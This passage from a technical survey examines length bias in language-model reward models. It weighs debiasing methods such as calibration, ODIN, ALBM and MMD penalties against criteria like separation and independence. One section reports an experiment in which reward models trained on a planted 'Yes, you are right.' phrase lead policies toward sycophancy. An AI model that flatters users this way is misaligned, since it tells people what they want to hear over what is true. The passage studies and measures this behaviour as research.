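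Suppose a yes-or-no question has answers of 50 and 150 words, and a legal question has answers of 450 and 550 words. The shorter and longer answers score 0 and 1 on the yes-or-no question, and $s$ and $s+1$ on the legal question, where $s$ is arbitrary. The covariance between length and reward is then 25 within prompts and $100s$ between prompts.

| Shift $s$ of the legal answers | Pooled correlation | Lead of the longer answer after subtracting the pooled straight line |
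|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0 | +1.00 |
| 0 | 0.24 | +0.94 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.99 | −0.94 |

All four rows describe the same preferences. In the first row, a test of pooled correlation shows no bias and the correction changes nothing, although the longer answer always wins. In the last row, the correction reverses every preference. The correction removes the length effect within each prompt only at $s = 4$, and it does so by coincidence.

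During training, a reward model can easily satisfy a pooled penalty by lowering its scores on prompts that attract long answers. This leaves the ranking loss unchanged, whereas changing which of two answers it scores higher may increase that loss. This would explain how ODIN reached a correlation of −0.03 and still preferred the longer answer in 73% of pairs, though a curved relation between reward and length might also contribute.

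Calibration has a similar weakness. Huang and colleagues assume that quality doesn't vary with length among answers to the same prompt, but they estimate the bias from all answers together, so differences between prompts affect the estimate. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested the calibration under best-of-N selection. On general instructions, the within-prompt correlations of the four leading reward models ended up negative. On school mathematics problems, the correlations of all five models ended up positive, and those of the same four were larger than before calibration.

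The remedy is to compare answers only with others to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues define a centred version of their measure, which subtracts each prompt's average from both the rewards and the features. With length as the only feature, the coefficient is

$$g_{\text{cent}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(r-\bar r_x)(\ell-\bar\ell_x)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell-\bar\ell_x)^2\big]}$$

where $\bar r_x$ and $\bar\ell_x$ are the averages for prompt $x$. A shift in the rewards for one prompt changes $r$ and $\bar r_x$ equally and cancels out. With two answers per prompt, this amounts to regressing the difference in reward on the difference in length, without an intercept, so ordinary preference pairs are enough to compute it. Huang and colleagues did something similar when they calibrated GPT-4 as a judge. GPT-4's verdicts compare two answers and give no separate scores, so they fitted the curve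 to the gap in reward as a function of the gap in length.

### A penalty that depends on the label

DIR, a method from Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, also works with differences between two answers. It replaces correlation with mutual information, which is zero only if two variables are fully independent and so can detect non-linear dependence. The stated aim is to maximise

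$$I(\text{preference};\, x, y, \bar y) - \lambda\, I(\text{preference};\, b)$$

where $y$ and $\bar y$ are the two answers, "preference" is the reward model's prediction and $b$ records the unwanted attribute. For length, $b$ is 1 if the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one and 0 otherwise.

Maximising the first term amounts to training with the usual ranking loss. Li and colleagues limit the second by limiting how much the network's internal state reveals about $b$. For each pair $i$, they take the difference $\Delta h_i$ between the network's final internal states for the chosen and the rejected answer, then alternate two steps:

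1. Train a small classifier $q$ to predict $b_i$ from $\Delta h_i$.
2. Train the reward model to minimise the ranking loss plus $\lambda$ times an estimated upper bound on the mutual information:

$$\hat I = \frac1B\sum_{i=1}^B\Big[\log q(b_i\mid\Delta h_i) - \frac1B\sum_{j=1}^B \log q(b_j\mid\Delta h_i)\Big]$$

This quantity measures how much better the classifier predicts a pair's own length label than the labels of the $B$ pairs in the batch. It is zero when $\Delta h$ does not help the prediction. In that case, the reward gap also contains no information about $b$, because it is a function of $\Delta h$.

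This requires reward and length to be independent only given the preference label, because every difference compares the chosen answer with the rejected one. If $\Delta h$ is independent of $b$, the chosen answer's lead in reward has the same distribution whether it is the longer or the shorter of the two. The reward model is then equally accurate on both kinds of pairs, which is separation with the preference label in place of quality. To enforce full independence of reward and length, Li and colleagues would have to put the two answers in random order and let $b$ record whether the first is longer.

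When length is partly informative, separation is the more sensible target, but a label that records only which answer won is a coarse measure of quality. In the worked example's pool, the better answer leads by an average of 1.25 standard deviations of helpfulness when it is longer and 0.92 when it is shorter. A perfect reward would have the same two average leads, so the classifier could partly predict $b$ from them, and the penalty would push the reward model to make them equal. The label $b$ also ignores the size of the length gap, treating five extra tokens the same as five hundred, so some dependence on length can survive even if the penalty reaches zero.

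Li and colleagues trained a reward model from Llama-3.1-8B on about 80,000 preference pairs. On RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of correct and incorrect answers, the pooled correlation between reward and length fell from 0.533 to 0.468. This was the lowest correlation among the methods they compared, but the drop is small for a method meant to remove dependence. A small drop is less surprising if the method enforces separation, since separation allows reward and length to be correlated.

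In the training data, the chosen answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 against 707 tokens, prompts included). Li and colleagues conclude from the 0.533 that a reward model trained with the ordinary ranking loss learns to favor longer answers even when the data don't. They may be right, but RM-Bench mixes chat, mathematics, code and safety prompts, so some of the 0.533 could come from differences between prompts. The training data don't rule this out.

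In RM-Bench's "easy" pairs the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in its "hard" pairs the incorrect answer does. With $\lambda = 10$, accuracy on hard pairs reached 64.4%, more than 16 points above the next-best method. Accuracy on easy pairs was 74.9%, compared with 88.9% at $\lambda = 1$. The stronger penalty brought the two accuracies closer together, as expected under separation, and overall accuracy rose slightly, from 69.4% to 70.2%.

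### Changing neurons while the model scores

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, look inside the reward model for the neurons that carry length. Their method, CIRM, needs no retraining:

1. Run the reward model on 500 examples from RewardBench and compute, for every neuron, the rank correlation between its activation at the last token and the length of the answer.
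2. Select the $k$ neurons with the highest correlations and the $k$ with the lowest, and record each one's median activation.
3. When scoring new answers, replace the activations of these neurons with their medians.

They do the same for paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and word overlap with the prompt. If $m^*$ stands for the medians, the gap between two answers becomes

$$r(x, y_1;\, m^*) - r(x, y_2;\, m^*)$$

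Shinoda and colleagues call this a *controlled direct effect*, the causal inference term for the effect of one variable on another with certain intermediate variables held fixed. Unlike the direct length effect, it holds a set of neurons fixed and allows helpfulness to vary.

CIRM enforces none of the statistical criteria. Neurons outside the ones it selects can still encode length, and the method includes no test of whether the final reward depends on it. Results differed between the two reward models in the study. When a model with 2 billion parameters picked the best and worst of several answers, the best was the longer of the two in 54.9% of cases before the intervention and 51.7% after it. For a larger model, the figure went from 63.2% to 63.4%. The intervention altered 1.7% of the neurons in the small model but only 0.085% in the large one.

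Accuracy on RewardBench rose by 0.1 to 0.2 points for both models, and Shinoda and colleagues stress that the method avoids the usual trade-off between accuracy on pairs where the longer response wins and on pairs where the shorter one wins. However, they chose $k$ for each feature using the same 500 labelled examples, presumably to maximise accuracy. This selection would have ruled out a stronger intervention that lowered accuracy, so the trade-off may be absent only because the intervention is weak. Choosing $k$ this way also makes CIRM, unlike calibration, dependent on preference labels.

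Their comparison with calibration shows that a stronger correction can balance one model and overcorrect another. On RM-Bench, calibration lowered the small model's accuracy on easy pairs from 86.7% to 69.5% and raised its accuracy on hard pairs from 45.7% to 67.0%, leaving the two nearly equal. The larger model's accuracy fell from 88.4% to 59.6% on easy pairs and rose from 49.8% to 80.1% on hard ones. Calibration had reversed its bias towards elaborate answers, while its overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%.

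### When zero correlation is the right target

The strongest practical argument for removing the correlation is that it needs no measure of quality, whereas separation and sufficiency do. Calibration works on any set of scored answers, even a few hundred, and can correct a reward model whose weights and training data the developer has never seen. Huang and colleagues corrected 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor. Removing the correlation is also correct in principle when the link between length and preference is wholly spurious, because it then discards no information about quality.

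Huang and colleagues add that calibration changes unbiased models little, because the weaker a model's correlation with length, the fewer of its rankings change. This holds only if correlation is a good measure of bias. In the worked example, an accurate reward correlates with length at 0.4 because longer answers are better, and calibration would alter it as much as it alters a biased reward with the same correlation. A developer can weaken the correction by multiplying the fitted curve by a constant below one, but choosing that constant well requires an estimate of how much better longer answers really are.

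Zhao and colleagues raise this problem when discussing the limitations of their own method. They ask whether the correlation between human preference and length "is truly zero", and give two reasons to doubt it. People often rate a thorough explanation with supporting evidence above a brief, vague one, and users sometimes ask for a long answer. The second reason suggests that the right correction depends on the prompt. A single curve fitted to all answers corrects for length in the same way whether the prompt asks for a detailed report or a yes-or-no answer, whereas a method by Bu and colleagues adjusts the weight of length to the prompt.

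## What is lost when longer answers really are better

How much is lost by removing the correlation between reward and length depends on how strongly length correlates with helpfulness. The worked example assumed a correlation of 0.4. Ratings, votes and reading experiments give some idea of the real figure, but they all measure helpfulness with some error.

### Ratings and votes

Hu and colleagues give a reason to expect some link between length and quality. They split quality into desirability and information mass. They measure information mass by conditional entropy, roughly how much of the answer a reader could not have predicted from the prompt. On their account, length helps only by making room for information, and only if the information is relevant. They had GPT-4 write long answers full of broad, unrelated detail, with about as much entropy as its ordinary answers, and the ordinary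 answers usually won. Prompting GPT-4 for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised its win rate against its ordinary answers from 50% to 70%.

GPT-4, the judge in these experiments, may give more weight to information than people do. In one example, people preferred a concise answer about whether a tweet was offensive, while GPT-4 preferred one with more than 500 words of reasoning.

Trained annotators seem to give length little weight. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), a data set of answers rated from 0 to 4 on several scales, helpfulness correlates at 0.08 with length and 0.06 with rated verbosity. In the older HelpSteer data, the correlation with verbosity was 0.26. The paper concludes that verbosity now influences annotators less. But stronger models wrote the newer answers, which were more verbose on average and varied less, so fewer of them may have been too short to be useful. If the correlation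 is 0.08, the formula from the worked example implies that an otherwise perfect reward with zero correlation to length would misorder fewer than 3% of pairs, compared with about 8% if the correlation is 0.26.

The average effect can be low even when effects on particular prompts are large. About 31% of the short written justifications in *HelpSteer3-Preference* contain a word such as "concise", "detailed" or "thorough", so annotators often consider length or detail when they choose.

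Length matters more in public votes. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. To separate style from substance, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds length to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z)$$

Here $\beta$ is each model's strength and $z$ is the normalised difference in length, divided by the combined length so that 20 extra tokens count for more in a short answer. The length coefficient $\gamma$ was 0.249, and no formatting coefficient exceeded 0.031. If $z$ is in standard deviations, a model whose answer is one standard deviation longer beats an equally strong model 56% of the time. In 2025, after the site was renamed LMArena, its *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reported a length coefficient of 0.238. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found the style coefficients fairly stable over time.

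However, $\gamma$ measures more than voters' taste for length. The regression gives each model a single strength, so if a model's longer answers are also its better ones, the regression attributes the difference in quality to length. LMSYS warns of this, giving the example of a step-by-step explanation that makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) shows that such coefficients can mislead. On its own voting platform, an answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. But the same kind of regression also showed a preference for answers that took longer to load. Hardly anyone enjoys waiting, so the coefficient must reflect something else. Scale AI suggests that users take a delay as a sign of careful work, or that the regression omits a relevant variable,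 and either explanation could apply to length too.

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, has since begun to measure part of quality directly by checking answers for errors. Its *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* contrasts this audit with style control, which corrects for the estimated influence of style. Arena has labelled more than two million claims for the audit and gives factuality a default weight of 25% in the combined ranking.

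Readers also differ in how much they value length. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 ratings by 1,396 people, comparing only answers to the same prompt. Length counted for less in the ratings of people who had asked for shorter answers, even in an earlier conversation, and for more among those who had asked for longer ones. Part of the dependence on length therefore reflects real differences in what people want. These differences are hard to use, though, because personal information improved the prediction of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points.

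### What short answers leave out

A vote records which answer someone liked, but some studies measure how the answer affected the reader. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people evaluated a language model's answers, some of them wrong, more accurately when the answers were medium-length than when they were short. Long answers brought no comparable benefit.

In *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026), students showed the least understanding after the longest replies. Concrete elaboration was associated with better understanding even after the researchers controlled for length. The study was observational, so it can't rule out that the tutor wrote more for students who were already confused.

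The clearest evidence of what short answers leave out comes from *Remembered as Brief* (2026). The researchers told models that a user preferred short answers, then checked which items of information the answers still contained. Some items were critical to the user's decision and others were optional.

| Model | Median words, without and with the preference | Critical items kept | Optional items kept |
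|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 478 → 84 | 88% → 70% | 45% → 23% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 530 → 152 | 96% → 89% | 61% → 37% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 258 → 144 | 94% → 87% | 57% → 41% |

Gemini cut 82% of its words and lost about a fifth of the critical items. Most of the added omissions came from the shorter length, since answers with and without the preference differed much less when they were equally long. So the models could remove many words while losing relatively few critical items. A policy trained with a reward that punishes length might choose its cuts less carefully than a model following an instruction.

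Together, these studies suggest that length helps up to a point that depends on the prompt and the reader. A correction that treats every extra word alike will penalize useful words too much in some cases and padding too little in others.

### Four reward models on the same data

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, tried to measure this loss. They used WebGPT, a set of 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open questions, and trained four reward models from Vicuna-7B:

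- a plain model with the usual ranking loss;
- a model trained on balanced data, in which the chosen answer is longer by a given amount as often as it is shorter by that amount;
- ODIN, the two-headed method from the previous section;
- their own method, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), which adjusts the weight of length to the prompt.

They split the test pairs by whether annotators chose the longer or the shorter answer, and reported how often each model failed to match the label. Going by the plain model's figures, annotators chose the longer answer in about 59% of pairs. The last column of the table is an estimate based on that share.

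| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Failures when annotators chose the longer answer | Failures when they chose the shorter answer | Model prefers the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 74% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 48% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 48% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 60% |

Bu and colleagues conclude that the balanced data and ODIN overcorrect. Both methods more than double the failures on pairs where the preferred answer is longer, and lower overall accuracy. A rule that always picked the longer answer would have done about as well as either method.

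The loss varies with the data. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, the balanced data and ODIN each lowered accuracy by more than six points. On a set of dialogues from Anthropic, they lowered it by less than half a point, even though they cut the correlation between reward and length by at least half.

### What the split can show

Bu and colleagues describe the two groups as "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" queries. Their examples are a request to explain something as if to a five-year-old, which calls for detail, and a question about what makes garlic spicy, which does not. But they assign each pair to a group by which answer the annotator chose, not by what the question asks for, so the garlic question counts as length-sensitive whenever the annotator chose the longer answer.

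Much of the pattern in the table follows from this definition. A judge who ignores content and picks the longer answer in 74% of pairs fails on 26% of the first group and 74% of the second. If the judge still ignores content but picks the longer answer in only 48% of pairs, the failure rates become 52% and 48%. Any method that makes a reward model choose the longer answer less often will tend to shift failures from the second group to the first.

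Annotators' bias adds to the problem. If they sometimes choose an answer just for its length, the first group includes pairs in which the shorter answer was better, and a perfect reward would be counted as failing on them. The second group contains few such mistakes, because annotators chose the shorter answer despite their bias. An unbiased reward could then fail more often on the first group, as the balanced-data model and ODIN do. If length is informative, better answers also tend to be better by a wider margin when they are longer, which has the opposite effect. The failure rates alone can't show how much each effect contributes.

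The accuracies on the two groups can still show whether a method changed the model's ability to tell winners from losers. Averaging them with equal weight removes the advantage of guessing "longer". The averages are 58.2% for the plain model, 59.2% for balanced data, 57.9% for ODIN and 61.5% for ALBM. The first three are about equal, so the two standard methods, balanced data and ODIN, seem to have removed a preference for length without making the model much better or worse at judging the rest.

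A rough calculation supports this. It assumes that the gaps between scores are normally distributed and subtracts a fixed amount from the longer answer's score in the plain model. When the deduction is large enough that the longer answer wins only half the pairs, accuracy falls to about 59.5%, close to the balanced-data model's 59.1%. A smaller deduction, which leaves the longer answer winning 60% of pairs as in ALBM, gives an accuracy of about 61%. ALBM reached 63.2%, about two points more than a uniform correction of the same strength.

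It is harder to say how much of the lost accuracy was a real loss for readers. Accuracy on these labels measures agreement with the annotators, including any preference they have for length. Anthis and Veitch's census experiment showed that a predictor can become less accurate on biased labels while becoming more accurate on the truth.

Evidence from the trained policies depends less on the original choices. Bu and colleagues trained a policy with each reward model, and GPT-4o compared each policy's answers with those of the policy trained on the plain reward. The table gives the percentages of wins and losses; the rest are ties.

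| Reward model used | Average answer length | All prompts | Prompts where the longer answer had won | Prompts where the shorter answer had won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 198 | 16–50 | 12–52 | 20–48 |
| Balanced data | 125 | 25–45 | 20–56 | 30–34 |
| ODIN | 206 | 28–31 | 26–40 | 30–22 |
| ALBM | 228 | 37–28 | 40–30 | 34–26 |

The policy trained on the plain reward averaged 261. ODIN's policy lost on prompts where a longer answer had won and came out ahead on the others. Here the definition of the groups cannot produce the result by itself, because only the prompts come from the original pairs and the answers are new. If GPT-4o favored long answers in general, ODIN would have been hurt in both groups. The difference suggests that some of these prompts call for longer answers, and that even a single human choice is some evidence of which ones.

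The comparison probably used only 100 prompts, though, because every percentage in the last two columns is even, as it would be with 50 prompts per group. With so few prompts, ALBM's lead of 37 to 28 could easily be chance. The balanced-data policy's 45–25 loss is less likely to be chance. That policy wrote much shorter answers than the starting model, as one would expect from a reward that penalizes length.

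### Letting the prompt set the weight of length

ALBM starts from ODIN's design but keeps the length score that ODIN throws away:

1. As in ODIN, two heads produce a quality score $r_Q$ and a length score $r_L$. ALBM also trains each head to predict the preference label by itself.
2. A third head reads only the prompt and produces a weight $w(x)$.
3. The final reward combines the three:

$$r(x,y) = r_Q(x,y) + w(x)\,r_L(x,y)$$

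4. Training minimises the usual ranking loss on this combined reward, so the third head learns how much length should count for each kind of prompt.

The published formulas do not force the weight to be positive, so the model could in principle learn to favour short answers to some questions. The extra heads lengthen each forward pass by less than 1%.

Whether this satisfies separation depends on the weight. In the worked example, removing the correlation with length from a perfect quality score leaves $Q - 0.4L$. Adding back $0.4L$ restores $Q$, which has no direct length effect. So the right weight for a prompt is the slope of helpfulness on length among answers to that prompt. It might be large for the lawyers' transaction checklist and negative for a yes-or-no question.

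But training chooses the weight that best predicts the labels, and for an imperfect reward model that weight is larger. With the noisy impression $X$ from the worked example, the quality score would be $X - 0.4L$, and the best prediction of helpfulness is

$$0.39\,(X - 0.4L) + 0.4L$$

Length now has a weight of about 1.0 relative to the quality score, instead of 0.4. This is the reward that satisfies sufficiency. ALBM therefore removes length from one part of the reward and then adds back as much of it as helps predict the labels. Even if annotators had no bias, padding an answer would still raise its reward on prompts where long answers are usually better.

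Annotators' bias can return by the same route. If they like long answers a little more than they should on every prompt, the third head can lower the loss by raising the weight on every prompt. ALBM scores the longer answer higher in about 60% of the WebGPT pairs, and annotators preferred the longer answer in almost the same share, but this agreement is good only if the annotators were right. A developer could estimate the bias from prompts where extra length can't help and subtract it from the weight everywhere, but this assumes that the bias is the same for all prompts.

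Bu and colleagues also tested whether the weight adapts sensibly, using questions from four online forums, including baking and legal advice. They lengthened the chosen answer and shortened the rejected one, then did the reverse. The absolute difference in accuracy between the two versions was the "length effect". Across the forums, ALBM's length effect followed the correlation between length and human ratings more closely than ODIN's did. This shows that the method adapts to people's ratings, which may include the same length bias. Because the length effect is an absolute value, it also doesn't show whether a model rewards or penalizes length.

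In further tests, ALBM was more accurate than the plain model on the Anthropic dialogues, but 0.3 to 1.7 points less accurate on the Stack Exchange questions and with two other base models. It beat balanced data and ODIN in all of these tests. Adapting the correction to the prompt seems to recover most of the accuracy that a uniform correction loses, but it is not reliably more accurate than no correction when judged against the labels.

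### Separating requested length from quality

In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) object to forcibly separating quality from length, because a user may ask for a certain length. Their method, presented at ICLR 2026, trains the reward model to check whether an answer's length fits the request.

In tests, ordinary reward models made surprisingly little use of the prompt. One model matched 62.8% of preference labels with the correct prompts, 65.2% when each prompt was replaced with the words "empty prompt", and 60.9% with prompts taken at random from other pairs. A reward model that barely uses the prompt cannot distinguish prompts that warrant a long answer from those that don't.

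Ordinary training compares two answers to one prompt. Response-conditioned modelling adds comparisons of two prompts for one answer:

1. Take the chosen answer from an ordinary pair and write a version of the prompt with a length limit that the answer breaks. For a 200-word answer, this might be "use 150 words or less".
2. Label the answer as better for the original prompt than for the prompt with the limit.
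3. Take the rejected answer and write a version of the prompt with a limit that it meets. Label the answer as better for that version than for the original prompt.
4. Train on these comparisons together with the original pairs, using the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

Both kinds of added comparison are necessary. With only the first, a model can learn that any length limit lowers the score, and with only the second, it can learn that any limit raises the score. When Cai and colleagues left out either kind, the model's accuracy at recognising whether an answer met the requested length fell below chance, and most of the improvement in judging quality disappeared.

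The test for length bias used GPT-4o to rewrite each test pair twice while preserving the meaning, once with the chosen answer longer and once with it shorter. A model that judged only by length would score 50%. Across six base models, ordinary reward models scored 54% to 61%, ODIN 56% to 68% and the new method 70% to 73%. In one reinforcement learning experiment, the average answer length was 277 with the new reward, 336 with ODIN and 597 with the ordinary reward. An AI judge also rated the answers trained with the new reward highest in quality.

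The rewritten pairs hold content fixed rather than helpfulness, so the length invariance they test is close to separation but not identical to it.

The training data do not enforce this invariance, however. Suppose the reward is $q(x,y) + t\ell$, where $t$ is a general preference for length. Each added comparison has the same answer on both sides, so $t\ell$ cancels and any value of $t$ fits equally well. The added labels follow from word counts, so annotators cannot bias them, but the original pairs still favour a positive $t$ if the annotators preferred longer answers. The improvement on the rewritten pairs is still large, perhaps because the model can fit the added comparisons only by using the prompt. All the models in the study had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so it is unclear whether larger ones would gain as much.

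The method also learns only from explicit limits. Many prompts, such as a lawyer's request for a transaction checklist, need a long answer but don't specify a length. ALBM can learn such unstated needs from preference labels, but it cannot distinguish them from annotators' taste.

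## Methods that hold quality fixed

A developer who wants to enforce separation needs a proxy for quality. Researchers have tried three: the preference label, verified correctness, and rewritten answers that differ in length but not in content. None of them is equivalent to helpfulness, so using them can leave the reward over-corrected or under-corrected for length.

### The preference label

Wang and colleagues trained reward models with one penalty in two forms, which makes theirs the most direct comparison of independence with separation. The penalty uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two distributions are:

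$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,P') = \sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big(\mathbb{E}_{P}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{P'}[f]\big)^2$$

The MMD is the largest difference between a function's average under $P$ and its average under $P'$, taken over a family $\mathcal F$ of smooth functions. Some of these functions respond to the average reward and others to the spread of rewards, so if the family is rich enough, an MMD of zero means that the two distributions are identical. Calibration equalises only the averages.

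Wang and colleagues sort answers into bins by length and compare the reward distributions of every pair of bins. The *marginal* version adds the result to the usual ranking loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} + \lambda\sum_{m,m'}\mathrm{MMD}\big(p_m(r),\,p_{m'}(r)\big)$$

Here $p_m(r)$ is the distribution of rewards in bin $m$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The *conditional* version makes the same comparison separately among the chosen answers and among the rejected ones:

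$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} + \lambda\sum_{y\,\in\,\{\text{chosen},\,\text{rejected}\}}\;\sum_{m,m'}\mathrm{MMD}\big(p_m(r\mid y),\,p_{m'}(r\mid y)\big)$$

The marginal version enforces independence, and the conditional version enforces separation with the preference label in place of quality. Wang and colleagues add the conditional version because developers mainly care how well a model produces answers of the chosen kind.

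Both versions pool answers to different prompts, so they share the weakness of a pooled correlation. Narrow bins also make the penalty noisy, because splitting a training batch of 128 pairs into 30 bins leaves about four chosen answers in each bin.

In their length experiments, Wang and colleagues trained policies from Llama-3 8B, a small open-weight model, with many settings of the MMD penalty. They compared these with 56 policies trained on an ordinary reward model, most of them with a length penalty. Policies trained with either version of MMD beat the starting model more often than those trained with the length penalty. When they ranked 50 answers to each prompt, a stronger MMD penalty moved shorter answers up the ranking. This confirms that the penalty works against length, but it can't show when the correction has gone far enough, because the ranked answers can also differ in content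 and helpfulness.

### A planted phrase

The marginal and conditional penalties differed most in an experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In each prompt, the user suggests an answer to a question. Wang and colleagues put "Yes, you are right." in front of the chosen answer in 80% of pairs and in front of the rejected answer in the other 20%. They trained a policy with each reward model and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. All 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the marginal penalty and 19.8% with the conditional penalty.

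Requiring all 50 answers to contain the phrase makes these figures hard to compare. If the phrase were equally likely on every prompt, they would correspond to 99.8%, 99.1% and 96.8% of individual answers. Its likelihood does vary by prompt, so the real differences are probably larger. Still, a policy could score 19.8% and use the phrase most of the time. The user's suggestion was also always correct, so the experiment measures a verbal habit more than a willingness to agree with mistakes.

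The result's support for the causal theory is open to interpretation. The researchers fixed the label first and placed the phrase according to it. Under Veitch and colleagues' theorem, a model should satisfy separation when the label causes the text, so the conditional version should do better, and it did. But Wang and colleagues' own causal diagram, which assumes biased annotators, supports using the marginal version.

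The way the marginal version lost fits the theory less well. A reward of 1 for every chosen answer and 0 for every rejected one, regardless of the phrase, averages 0.8 among answers with the phrase and 0.2 among those without. The marginal penalty would have to deduct 0.6 for the phrase to equalise these averages, so a policy trained on a fully independent reward should avoid the phrase, but the policy trained with the marginal penalty kept using it.

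A likely explanation is that the marginal penalty conflicts with the ranking loss. The phrase marks the winner in 80% of pairs, so a reward model that penalizes it will rank many of those pairs wrongly. The conditional penalty avoids this conflict because a reward that ignores the phrase satisfies it. The conditional version may therefore have performed better because it was easier to satisfy during training. Marginal independence would in principle over-correct here, but the marginal penalty was too weak to achieve it and so under-corrected.

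In the conditional result, the reward may have slightly penalized the phrase. The starting model had learned from the chosen answers and used the phrase by default, and a reward unaffected by the phrase would not have trained the policy to drop it.

### Unwanted features in the prompt

Wang and colleagues also tested the two versions on sentiment. They filtered three sets of reviews so that every positive review in a set was linked to one concept, such as food, and trained models to classify reviews as positive or negative. The bias score measures how much mentioning the concept shifts a model's prediction. The table averages the results over three concepts for each set.

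| Reviews | Penalty | Accuracy when the review mentions the concept | Average size of the bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | None | 70.1% | 13.9 |
| Yelp | Marginal | 97.7% | 3.8 |
| Yelp | Conditional | 98.6% | 0.6 |
| IMDB | None | 73.9% | 18.2 |
| IMDB | Marginal | 88.0% | 11.7 |
| IMDB | Conditional | 57.6% | 6.2 |
| Amazon | None | 67.0% | 9.9 |
| Amazon | Marginal | 65.3% | 2.3 |
| Amazon | Conditional | 82.4% | 1.8 |

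The conditional penalty left the least bias in all three sets, but on film reviews from IMDB it cut accuracy by 16 points, to a little above chance. One possible cause of the drop is that Wang and colleagues set the penalty three times as strong for IMDB as for the other two sets. A model that can barely classify reviews has little room for bias, so the low bias score on IMDB is only a limited success. Wang and colleagues leave the trade-off between bias and accuracy to future work.

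This experiment provides little evidence for choosing between independence and separation, because the two criteria don't conflict in it. The concept appears in the review, which is part of the prompt, and each prompt has one chosen and one rejected answer. Whether an answer is chosen is therefore unrelated to the concept, and a perfect reward satisfies both criteria. Length differs between the two answers in a pair, so the choice of criterion matters for length.

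In the last experiment, which used 35,567 examples that mention age, gender or race, the marginal version did better. It lowered an overall discrimination score from 0.121 with the ordinary reward model to 0.058, while the conditional version lowered it to 0.084. Much of this demographic detail is presumably in the prompts as well. Of the four experiments, only those on the planted phrase and on length clearly involve a feature that differs between the two answers.

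### Verified correctness

The answer to a school mathematics problem is right or wrong, whereas a preference label records one person's choice. Fein and colleagues use this to define their target as the absence of length-driven differences in reward at fixed correctness, "not global length neutrality". In their test on mathematics problems, an unbiased reward model should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one as often when the correct one is wordy as when it is concise.

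Their correction changes the reward model's internal state as it scores an answer:

1. Run the reward model on wordy and concise correct solutions to the same problems, and record its final internal state $h$ for each.
2. Subtract the average state for concise solutions from the average for wordy ones, and scale the result to unit length. This gives a direction $p$, called a probe.
3. When scoring new answers, remove the part of the state that lies along the probe:

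$$h_{\text{null}} = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

If a reward model's last step is linear, with score $w^\top h$, removing the probe direction $p$ from $h$ changes the score by $-(w^\top p)(p^\top h)$. The sign of $w^\top p$ depends on whether the model rewards or punishes wordiness, so the same procedure can correct either error. The two averages used to build the probe come from correct solutions to the same problems, so correctness mostly cancels out.

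The table gives results before and after the correction. The first two numeric columns show how often the reward model prefers the correct solution to the incorrect one. The last shows the rank correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2, which contains many other kinds of prompt.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Wordy correct solution | Correlation of reward and length |
|---|---|---|---|
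| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% | 0.61 → 0.07 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% | 0.47 → 0.50 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% | 0.30 → 0.31 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% | 0.37 → 0.44 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% | 0.27 → 0.31 |

Before the correction, all four newer models penalized wordiness by 7.5 to 25 points. The probe closed most of the gap for three of them but only a small part for Skywork Llama 8B. DeBERTa's 83.7% fell to about chance, so it had reflected length alone. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

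The correlations between length and reward are the clearest evidence here against using zero correlation as the target. The four newer models give higher rewards to longer answers overall, but lower rewards to wordier ones when correctness is fixed. A developer who saw only the positive correlations would conclude that the models favour length and would penalise long answers further. Repairing the bias at fixed correctness raised the correlation slightly in all four models, though only AllenAI's increase was clearly larger than sampling error.

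This evidence is limited because the correlations pool answers to different prompts, and length may affect the models' scores differently in mathematics than elsewhere. A small language model wrote the wordy solutions, and any mistakes it introduced would justify lower scores.

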